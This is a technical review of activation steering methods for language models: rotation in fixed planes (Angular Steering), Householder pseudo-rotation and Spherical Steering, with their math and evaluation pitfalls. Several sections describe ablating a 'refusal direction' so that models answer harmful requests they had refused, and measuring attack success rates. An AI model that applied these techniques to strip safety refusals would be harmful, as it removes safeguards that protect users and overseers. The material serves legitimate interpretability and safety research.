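# Steering language models by rotating activations in a two-dimensional plane

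## Activation steering and the problem that rotation is meant to solve

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing its activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, without retraining the model or changing its weights. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, change the sentiment of their writing, reduce toxic output, and make them more or less likely to refuse requests. The usual method adds a fixed vector to an activation. Newer methods rotate the activation within a two-dimensional plane, which changes its direction but not its length. The main argument for rotation is that keeping the length fixed helps prevent the nonsensical output that adding a large vector can cause.

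### The residual stream and its normalization

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the updates so far. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one point in the layers is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into probabilities for the next token.

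A normalization step stands in front of each block and rescales a copy of the activation before the block uses it. If h is the activation, one layer computes:

h ← h + Attention(Norm(h)), and then h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

(The attention block also receives the normalized activations of the earlier tokens.) Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 model families all use the same kind of normalization, RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced it as a cheaper substitute for an older method that also subtracted the mean. Its formula is:

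RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) / n)

Here n is the number of entries in h, g is the gain, a vector of n numbers that the model learns in training, and ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry. Dividing by RMS(h) places every activation on a sphere of radius √n, whatever its original norm (Euclidean length). The gain then stretches the sphere by a fixed factor along each coordinate, so the output always lies on an ellipsoid that depends only on the gain, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves. Zhang and Sennrich showed that rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged, because if h doubles, RMS(h) doubles too and the factor cancels. A block thus receives the direction of an activation but not its norm. The residual stream keeps the norm, because the normalization acts only on a copy.

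### How researchers find a concept direction

To steer a behavior, one needs a direction along which activations differ when the behavior is present or absent. Refusal is the most studied case. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the trace of this training in 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the activations at the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction, where the model has processed the whole request and has not yet begun its reply. They then averaged each group and subtracted:

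r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is the difference-of-means method. Dividing r by its norm gives the concept direction d, a vector of length one. The subtraction yields a separate candidate for every layer and token position, so Arditi and colleagues tested them all on another 32 prompts of each kind. They kept the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, with little other change in behavior.

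The same method can be applied to other behaviors by changing the examples. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) applies it to truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, using 256 pairs of contrasting completions for each direction. The meaning of the resulting vector is less certain. Arditi and colleagues concede that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same subtraction but disputes that one direction accounts for refusal.

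### Addition, ablation and the choice of strength

Two edits make use of d. Activation addition moves the activation along the concept direction by an amount α:

h′ = h + αd

Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along d:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d measures how far h extends along d. Ablation sets this component to zero, which leaves the activation at a right angle to the concept direction. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation at every layer and token position made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding r at a single layer had the opposite effect, making them refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that it could not provide them because yoga might be dangerous.

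Ablation needs no tuning, but it has no intermediate settings and cannot push an activation past zero to the opposite side of the concept. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense, and suggests as an explanation that a zero component along d need not correspond to any meaningful location in activation space.

Addition can be as weak or as strong as one likes, but α has no natural scale. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so norms tend to grow with depth, and the same α has different effects in different layers. Suppose an activation in an early layer has a norm of 10, one in a late layer has a norm of 200, and both start at a right angle to d. With α = 20, the early activation turns by about 63 degrees toward d and more than doubles in length, while the late one turns by about 6 degrees and hardly changes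 in length. An α that suits the late layer would be far too strong for the early one.

Arditi and colleagues avoided choosing α by adding r unscaled at the layer it came from, so that the size of the edit matched the gap between the two groups of prompts. This gives only one strength at one layer, so anyone who wants to vary the strength or steer at many layers has to choose α again. Vu and Nguyen tuned addition across all layers for a comparison and describe the search as complex and slow, since every layer needs its own coefficient and the coefficients have no upper bound, whereas a rotation needs only one angle.

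Even within a single layer, α gives only loose control. Aparin and Gaintseva describe steering in terms of the concept score, the cosine of the angle between an activation and d. Adding αd changes both this score and the activation's norm, by amounts that depend on the activation's original norm and its original angle to d. The same α therefore affects tokens in the same sentence differently.

*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) measured the resulting trade-off with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), an additive method that edits the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, before they enter the residual stream. The test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. At α = 15, the edit changed whether the model was right or wrong on 8.6% of the questions, mostly for the better.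 At α = 200, it did so on 34.2%, but more answers became wrong than became right, so accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model.

### Breakdown and its measurement

When steering is too strong, a model may produce gibberish, repeat a phrase endlessly, switch to another language, or lose the ability to answer questions it could answer before. These failures can all be called breakdown, but no single number measures them all.

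The most common measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token of a text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers compute it in two ways, which measure different things. The first, used by Pham and Nguyen, is to measure the steered model's perplexity on human text from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. A rise shows damage to the model's general ability to predict language. On this test, ITI with α = 50 raised the word-level perplexity of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 13.7 to 133.7. The same α raised that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 12.0 to over 4,300, which shows how poorly a value of α transfers between models. Aparin and Gaintseva use a similar test and report the ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity.

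Vu and Nguyen instead use the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered model's text. A very high value suggests gibberish, but a low value doesn't prove that the text is good, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can score close to 1, the minimum. Perplexity also depends on the content of the answer. Vu and Nguyen found that it dropped below the unsteered level where steering turned refusals into harmful answers. They take this as a sign that the model still assigns a higher probability to harmful text than to the refusals it learned in safety training. A shift in this kind of perplexity can therefore reflect a successful change in behavior without any damage.

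Benchmark accuracy offers a second check, with similar complications. Arditi and colleagues edited models' weights to ablate refusal and compared the largest model of each of five families before and after. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in all five, and they suggest that its questions on misinformation and stereotypes are closely related to refusal. Scoring rules can also mislead. Vu and Nguyen note that a steered model may solve a grade-school mathematics problem but fail the strict version of the test because the answer is in the wrong format. Where a benchmark only compares the probabilities of fixed answer options, as in the TruthfulQA test of Pham and Nguyen, the model writes no text, so a tendency to repeat itself can go unnoticed. Arditi and colleagues call every coherence metric they used flawed and rely on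 several at once.

### How researchers score refusal

The target behavior is also hard to measure. The simplest method is phrase matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This catches memorized refusals but misses polite deflections worded differently. It also depends on the language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) scores refusal by the probability of typical opening tokens, which must be chosen again for each language. For the study of breakdown, the more serious weakness is that phrase matching can't distinguish a model that produces gibberish from one that complies, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases either.

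Evaluations usually also use a harm classifier, a separate model that labels a reply as harmful or not. Examples are Meta's Llama Guard and the classifier from the HarmBench test suite. The harmful-response rate, which most papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful reply. Harm classifiers err in the other direction, because gibberish counts as harmless and so a collapsed model can look safe.

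Phrase-matching and classifier scores can differ widely. When Vu and Nguyen ablated the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, phrase matching found refusals in only about 10% of replies to harmful prompts, yet the classifiers labeled just 3% to 4% of replies harmful. Most replies were thus neither stock refusals nor harmful answers, but the scores don't show whether they were tactful deflections or something less coherent. Partly to find out, Vu and Nguyen had a larger language model sort replies into direct answers, reluctant answers, harmless redirections and refusals. The classifiers can also give different results. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under activation addition, Llama Guard 3 labeled 99% of replies harmful, while HarmBench labeled 66% harmful.

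### The claim behind rotation

The argument for rotation combines two claims. The first is that an activation's direction encodes the behavior, so rotating the activation is enough to steer the model. The second is that the model stays coherent if the activation's norm doesn't change.

In 2024, Pham and Nguyen argued that an activation's direction holds its meaning and its magnitude holds the intensity of that meaning. They observed that activations within one layer of a model have roughly the same norm, and concluded that an edit must preserve that norm. They argue that addition can do this only when it is too weak to change the model's behavior. The ITI results are consistent with this account, but they do not show that the change in norm causes the damage, because a larger α also changes the activation's direction more.

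Vu and Nguyen made a related argument in 2025, based on model architecture. Because RMSNorm discards length before every block, they treat direction as the core unit of representation and rotation as the principled way to edit it. A heading in their conference presentation of *Angular Steering* states their conclusion: "Interventions should be norm-preserving". They also expect coherent output because rotating within one fixed plane leaves directions outside that plane untouched. If their method does keep models coherent, restricting rotation to one plane could be as much the reason as keeping the norm constant.

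Norm preservation has since become a common design choice. For example, the spherical methods in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) rotate a normalized activation and then restore its original norm. Aparin and Gaintseva object that the underlying assumptions had received too little scrutiny. They treat the direction claim and the norm claim as separate questions, because behavior could depend on direction alone while coherence still depends on a norm that is free to change. A behavior that can be read from the norm alone, or that shifts when the norm changes at a fixed angle, would count against the direction claim. It would count against the norm claim if models broke down when activations were rotated at their original norm, or if a different norm made the same rotation safer.

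## Angular Steering: rotation in one fixed plane

Angular Steering changes an activation's direction while keeping its norm. Vu and Nguyen presented it at an ICML workshop in 2025 and published the full paper at NeurIPS later that year. They choose one steering plane before steering begins and use it for every token and every layer. While the model runs, the method splits each activation into a part in the plane and a part perpendicular to it, then rotates the first and leaves the second unchanged.

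### Building the plane

To steer refusal, Vu and Nguyen used 416 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark and 512 harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. For each instruction, they recorded the model's activations at the last token. They used the normalized copy of the residual stream that enters each attention block and each MLP, whereas Arditi and colleagues had used the raw stream. This gives two recording points per layer, or 56 for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Normalization largely evens out the lengths of the activations, so a prompt can't dominate an average just because its activation is long.

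At each recording point, the difference-of-means method gave them one candidate direction dᵢ. They then compared every candidate with all the others and kept the one with the highest average cosine similarity:

d = the dᵢ with the largest value of (1/M) Σⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here M is the number of recording points, and d is rescaled to length one. The candidates exclude a point near the final layer, where the refusal signal spikes. Vu and Nguyen suspect that the model filters its output there, just before it produces a token.

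This rule doesn't require testing the model's replies, whereas Arditi and colleagues checked how each candidate direction changed behavior. Vu and Nguyen concede that tuning by hand might steer better, but say they wanted to study control rather than maximize performance. Their rule picks a direction on which many layers agree, which is not necessarily the one that changes behavior most.

A plane needs a second axis. For this they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the candidates and took the first principal component, p. Because p usually overlaps with d, they subtracted the overlap and rescaled the remainder:

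b₁ = d

b₂ = (p − (p·b₁)b₁) / ‖p − (p·b₁)b₁‖

The two axes now have length one and are perpendicular. Angles in the plane are measured from b₁, so 0° is the concept direction and 180° is its opposite.

The angles in between depend partly on the sign chosen for the principal component p, which is arbitrary because p and −p describe the same line of variation. Switching the sign exchanges 90° and 270° but leaves 0° and 180° in place, so an angle such as 60° may not mean the same thing in two models. The paper also doesn't specify whether the PCA first subtracts the average of the candidates, as standard PCA does. Without that step, p would lie close to the average candidate, and therefore close to b₁, and b₂ would come from the small difference between them.

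### Turning by an offset and turning to a target

There are two ways to rotate an activation in this plane. An offset rotation turns every activation by the same angle φ. A target rotation turns each activation by whatever angle brings it to a fixed position θ, which is the same for all activations.

The offset rotation multiplies h by this matrix:

R = I − (b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ) + [b₁ b₂] R(φ) [b₁ b₂]ᵀ

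I is the identity matrix, and b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ extracts the in-plane part of a vector, so subtracting it from I leaves only the off-plane part. The last term rotates the two in-plane coordinates of h with the two-dimensional rotation matrix R(φ) and puts the result back into the plane. If h has coordinates c₁ and c₂ along the two axes, the new coordinates are c₁ cos φ − c₂ sin φ and c₁ sin φ + c₂ cos φ.

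One could reach a target angle with the same matrix by measuring the current angle of each activation, working out how far it is from θ, and building a new matrix for that difference. Vu and Nguyen use a shortcut that avoids measuring the current angle:

h′ = h − proj(h) + |proj(h)|·v(θ), where v(θ) = cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂

Here proj(h) is the in-plane part and |proj(h)| is its length. The formula replaces the in-plane part with a vector of equal length at angle θ. Since v(θ) is the same for every activation, a program can compute it once in advance.

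For example, let h = (3, 4, 12), and let the first two coordinates define the steering plane, with the concept direction along the first. The in-plane part is (3, 4), which has length 5 and makes an angle of about 53° with the concept direction. The off-plane part is 12, and the norm of the whole vector is 13. A second activation, (−3, 4, 12), has the same norm, but its component along the concept direction is negative.

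| Edit | Result for (3, 4, 12) | Result for (−3, 4, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Target 0° | (5, 0, 12) | (5, 0, 12) |
| Target 180° | (−5, 0, 12) | (−5, 0, 12) |
| Offset 90° | (−4, 3, 12) | (−4, −3, 12) |

All six results still have norm 13. The two activations stay distinct under the offset rotation, and rotating them back by 90° would recover the originals. Under the target rotation they become identical. The only thing left of the in-plane part is its length, so the information about which side of the concept the activation started on is lost. This is useful for someone who wants the same behavior whatever the prompt, whereas a 180° offset would move refusing activations to the complying side and complying ones to the refusing side. But if later layers depend on information about whether the prompt was harmful, a target rotation removes the part of it that lay in the plane.

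A target of 0° changes almost every activation, unlike an offset of 0°, which changes none. Dang and Ngo (2026) overlook this distinction in *Selective Steering* when they assume the shortcut should leave h unchanged at θ = 0°, show that it doesn't, and conclude that the formula fails to preserve the norm. In the example, a target of 0° changes the vector but keeps its norm at 13. Their own method uses the offset matrix, so an angle of 180° takes h = (3, 4, 12) to (−3, −4, 12) in their method and to (−5, 0, 12) in Angular Steering. A comparison between the two methods therefore also compares offset rotation with target rotation.

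### Where the edit acts and how far it can reach

Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation after the normalization step before every attention block and every MLP. They say it would also work on raw activations but would take more computation. The rotation directly changes only the normalized copy that the block takes as input. The residual stream changes indirectly, when the block adds an update computed from the rotated copy. The stream still contains its original component along the concept direction, so the next normalization step produces a copy that also contains it, and the rotation has to be applied again. This helps explain why the standard version steers at every such point in the model.

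The off-plane part limits the effect of the rotation. The concept score of h = (3, 4, 12) is 3/13, or about 0.23. A target of 0° aligns the whole in-plane part with the concept direction, but raises the score only to 5/13, or about 0.38. No angle can raise it further, because the maximum score is the length of the in-plane part divided by the norm of the activation. The whole activation also turns much less than its in-plane part. Moving from 53° to a target of 180° turns the in-plane part by 127°, but the angle between (3, 4, 12) and (−5, 0, 12) is only about 40°.

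Two activations steered to the same target can therefore end up with different concept scores, depending on how much of each lies in the plane. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* criticizes Angular Steering for this, arguing that a fixed plane makes it hard to reach a chosen degree of alignment with the concept and can weaken steering. However, the rotation also leaves the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged. A method that guarantees a high concept score while preserving the activation's length has to shrink that part.

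### Why all layers share one plane

An alternative to a fixed plane is a separate plane for each activation, spanned by the activation and the concept direction. Aparin and Gaintseva use such planes. Vu and Nguyen show that addition and ablation also move activations within them, but give three reasons for preferring a fixed plane.

The most convincing argument for a fixed plane concerns interference. An activation carries everything the model has computed about a token, and rotating it in a plane that contains the whole activation leaves none of that information protected. Turning h = (3, 4, 12) to 0° in the plane it spans with the concept direction would give (13, 0, 0), erasing the information in the other two coordinates. The same turn in the fixed plane gives (5, 0, 12), which preserves the third coordinate. A smaller turn would do less damage, but every turn in the activation's own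 plane rescales all the components outside the concept direction by the same factor. Vu and Nguyen also tested both kinds of plane and found the fixed one much less prone to breakdown in most models.

The argument that rotation protects unrelated features assumes that they lie at nearly right angles to the plane. If a feature lies at a slant to the plane, rotation changes the activation's score on it, even though the off-plane part of the activation stays the same. Suppose a later block reads another feature along (0.6, 0, 0.8). The original activation scores 11.4 on that feature, and after steering to 180° it scores 6.6. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* objects more generally that directions in real models are unevenly spread and often overlap, so the damage depends on which way an edit moves the activation. The paper proposes a method that takes these overlaps into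 account.

A further reason is that concepts seem to keep roughly the same direction from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen cite earlier work to this effect and find high similarity among the candidates from layers where refusal is strong, which supports a shared concept direction in those layers but less so in the others. This similarity is in some tension with the way they build the plane, since b₂ exists only because the candidates differ. Some of the difference may come from normalization. Each normalization step has its own gain, so even a direction that stayed constant in the residual stream would look somewhat different at each recording point.

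Their remaining reason, that finding a plane for each activation takes a lot of computation, is weaker. It takes one dot product with the concept direction, one subtraction and one rescaling, which is little computation compared with a layer's matrix multiplications.

Later papers don't always describe the method this way. *ORBIT* (2026), which extends rotation to several attributes at once, describes Angular Steering as working in the plane of the concept direction and the activation's own remainder. Vu and Nguyen used that plane to derive the link with addition and to compare their method's effect on refusal with that of addition and ablation, but the method they propose uses the fixed plane.

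### The case for the second axis

The concept direction is an obvious first axis, but the second axis needs more justification. Vu and Nguyen describe the ideal plane as parallel to the true concept direction and perpendicular to features unrelated to the behavior. They regard the candidate directions from different layers as approximations of one true direction. On this view, the main axis along which the candidates vary reflects their error, and a plane containing this axis should contain the true direction or come close to it.

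If they are right, adjusting the angle can correct for a poor estimate of the concept's direction. Suppose the true direction lies in the plane, 20° from the chosen candidate. The concept would then be strongest at 20° instead of 0°, and trying angles around the whole circle would reveal this. Vu and Nguyen say that the full circle makes the method less dependent on the quality of the extracted direction. But adjusting the angle can correct only errors within the plane.

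The second axis also affects what the intermediate angles do. Ablation turns (3, 4, 12) into (0, 4, 12), removing only the concept component. Target angles of 90° and 270° also remove it, but they give (0, 5, 12) and (0, −5, 12), which lie at opposite ends of the second axis. The angles θ and 360° − θ give the same component along the concept direction, so any difference in behavior between them must come from b₂. Changing the angle therefore affects more than the strength of one concept, since between 0° and 180° it replaces some of the concept with some of whatever the second axis represents.

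It is uncertain what the axis represents. When Vu and Nguyen plot the candidates on the plane for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the candidates shift smoothly from one recording point to the next. Vu and Nguyen take this as support for a refusal feature that evolves gradually with depth, but other things could cause the shift, including the different gains. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from separate collections, which may differ in topic and style as well as harm. PCA picks out the largest variation, whether or not it is related to the behavior. Vu and Nguyen attribute a drop in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's benchmark accuracy between 160° and 280° to a competing feature in the plane, which suggests that the plane can contain unrelated features.

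Vu and Nguyen tested how much the choice of axes matters by replacing them with random directions. When both axes were random, steering had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed erratically and often wrote incoherent text. So the effect depends on the plane of rotation. When they kept the concept direction and randomized only the second axis, most models responded less strongly and less smoothly. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct remained easy to control, and in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the range of angles that produced refusals moved around the circle without disappearing.

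These results suggest that the PCA axis usually helps, though perhaps for a simpler reason than Vu and Nguyen give. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an activation typically has only a small component along a random direction, so with a random second axis, its in-plane part would be barely longer than the concept component alone. In the example, h would have an in-plane length of about 3 instead of 5, and a target of 180° would move its first coordinate to −3 instead of −5. The PCA axis may steer better because it makes the in-plane part longer, not because it captures variation in refusal. Steering with an unrelated axis along which activations have equally large components could distinguish the two explanations.

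Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that they chose the planes heuristically and that the choice may not carry over well to other behaviors or model designs. Dang and Ngo build their plane the same way and also acknowledge that it "lacks theoretical guarantees for optimality". They suggest replacing the PCA axis with the second-best direction for separating the two groups of prompts, or searching for the best plane directly. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found no consistent relation between the angle and a model's tendency to agree with its user, which gives some support to the concern about other behaviors.

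### The adaptive gate

The basic method rotates every activation, including those that show no sign of the concept. Adaptive Angular Steering adds a gate m:

h′ = h + m · (|proj(h)|·v(θ) − proj(h)), where m = 1 if h·b₁ > 0, and m = 0 otherwise

The formula reduces to the target rotation when m is 1 and leaves the activation unchanged when m is 0. In the example, the gate turns (3, 4, 12) to the target and leaves (−3, 4, 12) alone. Vu and Nguyen introduced the gate because harmful and harmless prompts tend to fall on opposite sides of zero along the concept direction, so it's possible to correct one group without disturbing the other. They used the gated version in most of their experiments, after finding that the ungated one could make smaller models incoherent.

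The gate works separately for each token at each point where the method edits the model. It can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts only where the two groups lie on opposite sides of zero. Dang and Ngo measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In early layers both groups lay near zero and overlapped heavily, so the sign of the component there barely indicates whether a prompt is harmful. In the middle layers harmful prompts were clearly positive and harmless ones clearly negative, and the gap narrowed again toward the final layers. Dang and Ngo therefore gate whole layers. They steer a layer only if the two group averages have opposite signs along the concept direction, and they rotate every activation in the layers they steer.

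Vu and Nguyen's gate allows rotation only for activations that already point toward the concept, so it suits suppression better than induction. The adaptive method would leave most activations from harmless requests unchanged, since they lie on the negative side. It can strengthen refusal in activations that already point toward it, but creating refusal elsewhere would require the ungated version or a different threshold. Vu and Nguyen note that users may change the threshold.

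The gate also makes the edit discontinuous, so two nearly identical activations can end up far apart. With a target of 180°, (0.1, 5, 12) becomes roughly (−5, 0, 12), while (−0.1, 5, 12) is unchanged. When the first coordinate is near zero, a small change in a prompt's wording could decide whether a token receives the full edit or none. A gradual gate would avoid this, but it would no longer bring every edited activation to the same angle, and an activation partway between its old and new positions would generally have a smaller norm.

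### Computational cost

Building the plane takes about 15 minutes on one Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU. To measure how much steering slows generation, Vu and Nguyen added the adaptive method to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and compared its speed with and without steering on six models. Steering slowed Gemma-2-9B-IT the least, by 0.2% (from 3,398 to 3,391 tokens per second), and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the most, by 3.8% (from 7,592 to 7,304). The method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* adds a similar overhead of 0.9% to 4%, so speed is not a strong reason to choose one over the other.

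Even this loss is probably larger than necessary. Vu and Nguyen extract the in-plane part of each activation by multiplying the activation by a stored n × n matrix, where n is the number of entries in the activation. All layers share the matrix, so its memory use doesn't grow with the model's depth, but the computation for each edit grows with the square of n. The same in-plane part can be computed from two dot products, as (h·b₁)b₁ + (h·b₂)b₂. The computation then grows only in proportion to n, which is the scaling Dang and Ngo list for the method. For n = 4,096, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while the two axes together have 8,192.

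Finding a good angle takes more time than building the plane. Vu and Nguyen tested 36 angles per model, in steps of 10° around the full circle. Generating the replies took about 10 minutes on one GPU, and scoring them with phrase matching and two harm classifiers took about another 10. Checking benchmark accuracy for signs of breakdown took about four hours.

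## Rotation in a plane set by each activation: Householder pseudo-rotation and spherical steering

Angular Steering turns only the part of an activation that lies in its fixed plane, which limits how closely the activation can align with a concept. Householder pseudo-rotation and Spherical Steering remove this limit by rotating each activation in its own plane, which contains the activation and a direction associated with the behavior. The whole activation therefore turns and can reach any angle to that direction. The two methods differ in how they find the direction, how far they turn each activation and which activations they leave unchanged.

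### Reflecting an activation

A Householder reflection sends a vector to its mirror image on the other side of a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. In two dimensions a hyperplane is a line, and in three it is a plane. Here it passes through the origin. If u is the unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, called its normal, the reflection of h is:

Hh = h − 2(h·u)u, where H = I − 2uuᵀ

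Directional ablation subtracts an activation's component along a direction u, which leaves the activation on the hyperplane orthogonal to u. A reflection subtracts that component twice, which moves the activation to the same distance on the other side of the hyperplane. Only the sign of the component along u changes, so the norm stays the same.

Alston Householder showed in 1958 that for any two vectors of equal length, some reflection turns one into the other. In principle, a reflection could therefore move an unwanted activation to any position at the same distance from the origin, but each activation would need its own reflection. Pham and Nguyen instead learn one reflection for each layer they edit, then adjust the position of each reflected activation.

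### How Householder pseudo-rotation works

The method learns from examples of good and bad behavior. For truthfulness, Pham and Nguyen used 45% of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA and paired each with correct and incorrect answers. They ran each question-answer pair through the model and recorded the activations at the answer's tokens. Activations from correct answers are positive examples, and those from incorrect answers are negative examples.

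In each layer they train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and converts it into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w·h)

Here w is the vector of learned weights, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the binary cross-entropy, averaged over all pairs and tokens:

L_probe = mean of [−log p(h⁺) − log(1 − p(h⁻))]

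The probe's loss is small when it gives positive activations (h⁺) a probability near 1 and negative ones (h⁻) a probability near 0. The boundary between the two classes is the hyperplane perpendicular to w, which serves as the mirror, with unit normal u = w/‖w‖.

Most linear probes also learn a bias, a constant that can shift the boundary away from the origin. Pham and Nguyen omit it, so the side on which an activation falls depends only on its direction. Omitting it also guarantees that the reflection preserves the norm, since reflecting across a hyperplane that missed the origin would change the lengths of most vectors. However, a boundary through the origin may separate the groups less well. For example, if both groups lie on the same side of the origin along some direction, with the positive group farther out, no hyperplane perpendicular to that direction can pass through the origin and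 also between the groups, so the probe has to find another boundary.

A small neural network with four layers then predicts how far to turn each activation:

γ(h) = π · σ(MLP(h))

This MLP is an added network, not one of the language model's own blocks. Its output lies between 0 and π radians, or 0° and 180°. The loss for the angle is:

L_angle = mean of [(γ(h⁻) − ∠(h⁻, h⁺))² + γ(h⁺)²]

The first term trains the network to predict the angle between a negative activation and the positive activation at the same token position in the other answer. The second trains it to predict an angle of zero for positive activations. Because the loss matches tokens by position, the target angle reflects differences in wording as well as truthfulness. Training minimizes the sum L_probe + L_angle.

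When the model runs, the probe serves as a gate. If p(h) rounds to 1, the activation stays as it is. If it rounds to 0, the method computes the reflection Hh and the angle ρ between h and Hh, and combines the two vectors:

h′ = (sin γ / sin ρ) · Hh + (sin(ρ − γ) / sin ρ) · h

The formula returns the original activation h when γ = 0 and its reflection Hh when γ = ρ. For other values, it rotates h by γ in the plane of h and Hh without changing its length.

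If the activation is h = (−3, 4) and the mirror has normal u = (1, 0), the component of h along u is negative, so the gate selects it. Its reflection is (3, 4), and the angle between the two is 73.7°. If the network predicts 40°, the formula gives 0.670 · (3, 4) + 0.579 · (−3, 4), or about (0.27, 4.99), which still has length 5. The hyperplane lies halfway between the activation and its reflection, 36.9° from each. A turn of less than 36.9° would leave the activation on the negative side. The method allows this because the angle network doesn't take the hyperplane's position into account.

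### Why it is only a pseudo-rotation

Pham and Nguyen call the method a pseudo-rotation because it imitates a rotation without computing a rotation matrix. They note that the usual procedure for finding such a matrix takes a number of operations proportional to n³ for an activation with n entries, and that storing a separate matrix for each activation would take too much memory. Reflecting the activation and then adjusting its angle takes much less computation and memory.

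The method rotates any single activation exactly, since the activation keeps its length and turns by γ within a plane. But the method as a whole isn't a rotation of the space, because a rotation would preserve the angle between any two activations. In the example, (−3, 4) turns by 40° while the gate leaves (3, 4) unchanged, so the angle between them shrinks from 73.7° to 33.7°.

The same edit can be made without the reflection. The reflection Hh differs from the activation h only by a multiple of the normal u, so h and Hh span the same plane as h and u. The edit could therefore rotate h directly toward u, using one dot product to find the angle between them.

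A more serious limitation is the assumption that the desired positive activation lies in this plane. The network learns the angle to the positive activation, while the probe alone determines which way to turn. Suppose the normal is (1, 0, 0), the negative activation is (−3, 4, 0) and its positive counterpart is (4, 4, 7). The two activations are 84.9° apart. Turning the negative activation by that angle gives about (3.7, 3.3, 0), which is on the right side of the hyperplane but still 51° from the positive activation. Such mismatches are likely to be common in a space with thousands of dimensions. Pham and Nguyen defend the assumption by pointing to the method's accuracy, which shows that the edit is useful but not that the rotated activation matches the positive one.

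Pham and Nguyen also tested the reflection without the angle network. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct answer, the accuracy of all three models stayed within half a percentage point of the unsteered level, while the full method raised it by 22 points in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They conclude that an activation has to reach the correct angle, not just the positive side.

Reflection alone might do so little because activations may be nearly perpendicular to u, in which case they lie close to the mirror and hardly move. An activation with a cosine of −0.05 to u is only 5.7° from its mirror image. Turning it by 60° would change it far more, raising the cosine to 0.84 and shrinking the component perpendicular to u to 54% of its former size. So the angle network may matter mainly because it allows much larger turns than reflection does, and the ablation doesn't show how much depends on fitting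 the angle to each activation. Testing one constant angle for all negative activations would help answer that.

Pham and Nguyen edit the five layers with the most accurate probes. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this lowered the speed by 15%, from 2.33 to 1.98 samples per second. Editing one layer lowered it by 6%, and editing ten lowered it by 26%.

### Spherical Steering and movement along an arc

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) replaces both trained components with formulas. It applies the difference-of-means method to activations at the last token of positive and negative answers. This gives a concept direction d for each layer, which the paper calls a prototype.

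Activation addition uses the same kind of direction. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) therefore group Spherical Steering with contrastive activation addition, an additive method, and say that such methods differ mainly in how they apply the direction. They measured the average shift that each method caused for 20 human values in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, then compared the similarities among these shifts with those that a psychological theory of values predicts. The rank correlation was 0.40 for rotation and 0.46 for addition, so rotation reproduced the predicted relations among the values no better than addition did.

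To apply the direction, You and colleagues use spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, a formula that Ken Shoemake published in 1985 for computer animation. Let ω be the angle between the activation and d, and let t be the fraction of that angle to cover:

h′ = ‖h‖ · [ (sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω) · h/‖h‖ + (sin(tω) / sin ω) · d ]

The terms in brackets give a unit vector on the shortest arc from the activation's direction to d, and multiplying by ‖h‖ restores the original length. At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 it points exactly along d. In between, its angle to d is (1 − t)ω, so the new concept score is cos((1 − t)ω). The formula is undefined when ω is 0° or 180°. At 0°, You and colleagues leave the activation unchanged. At 180° there is no single shortest arc, but an activation is very unlikely to point exactly away from d.

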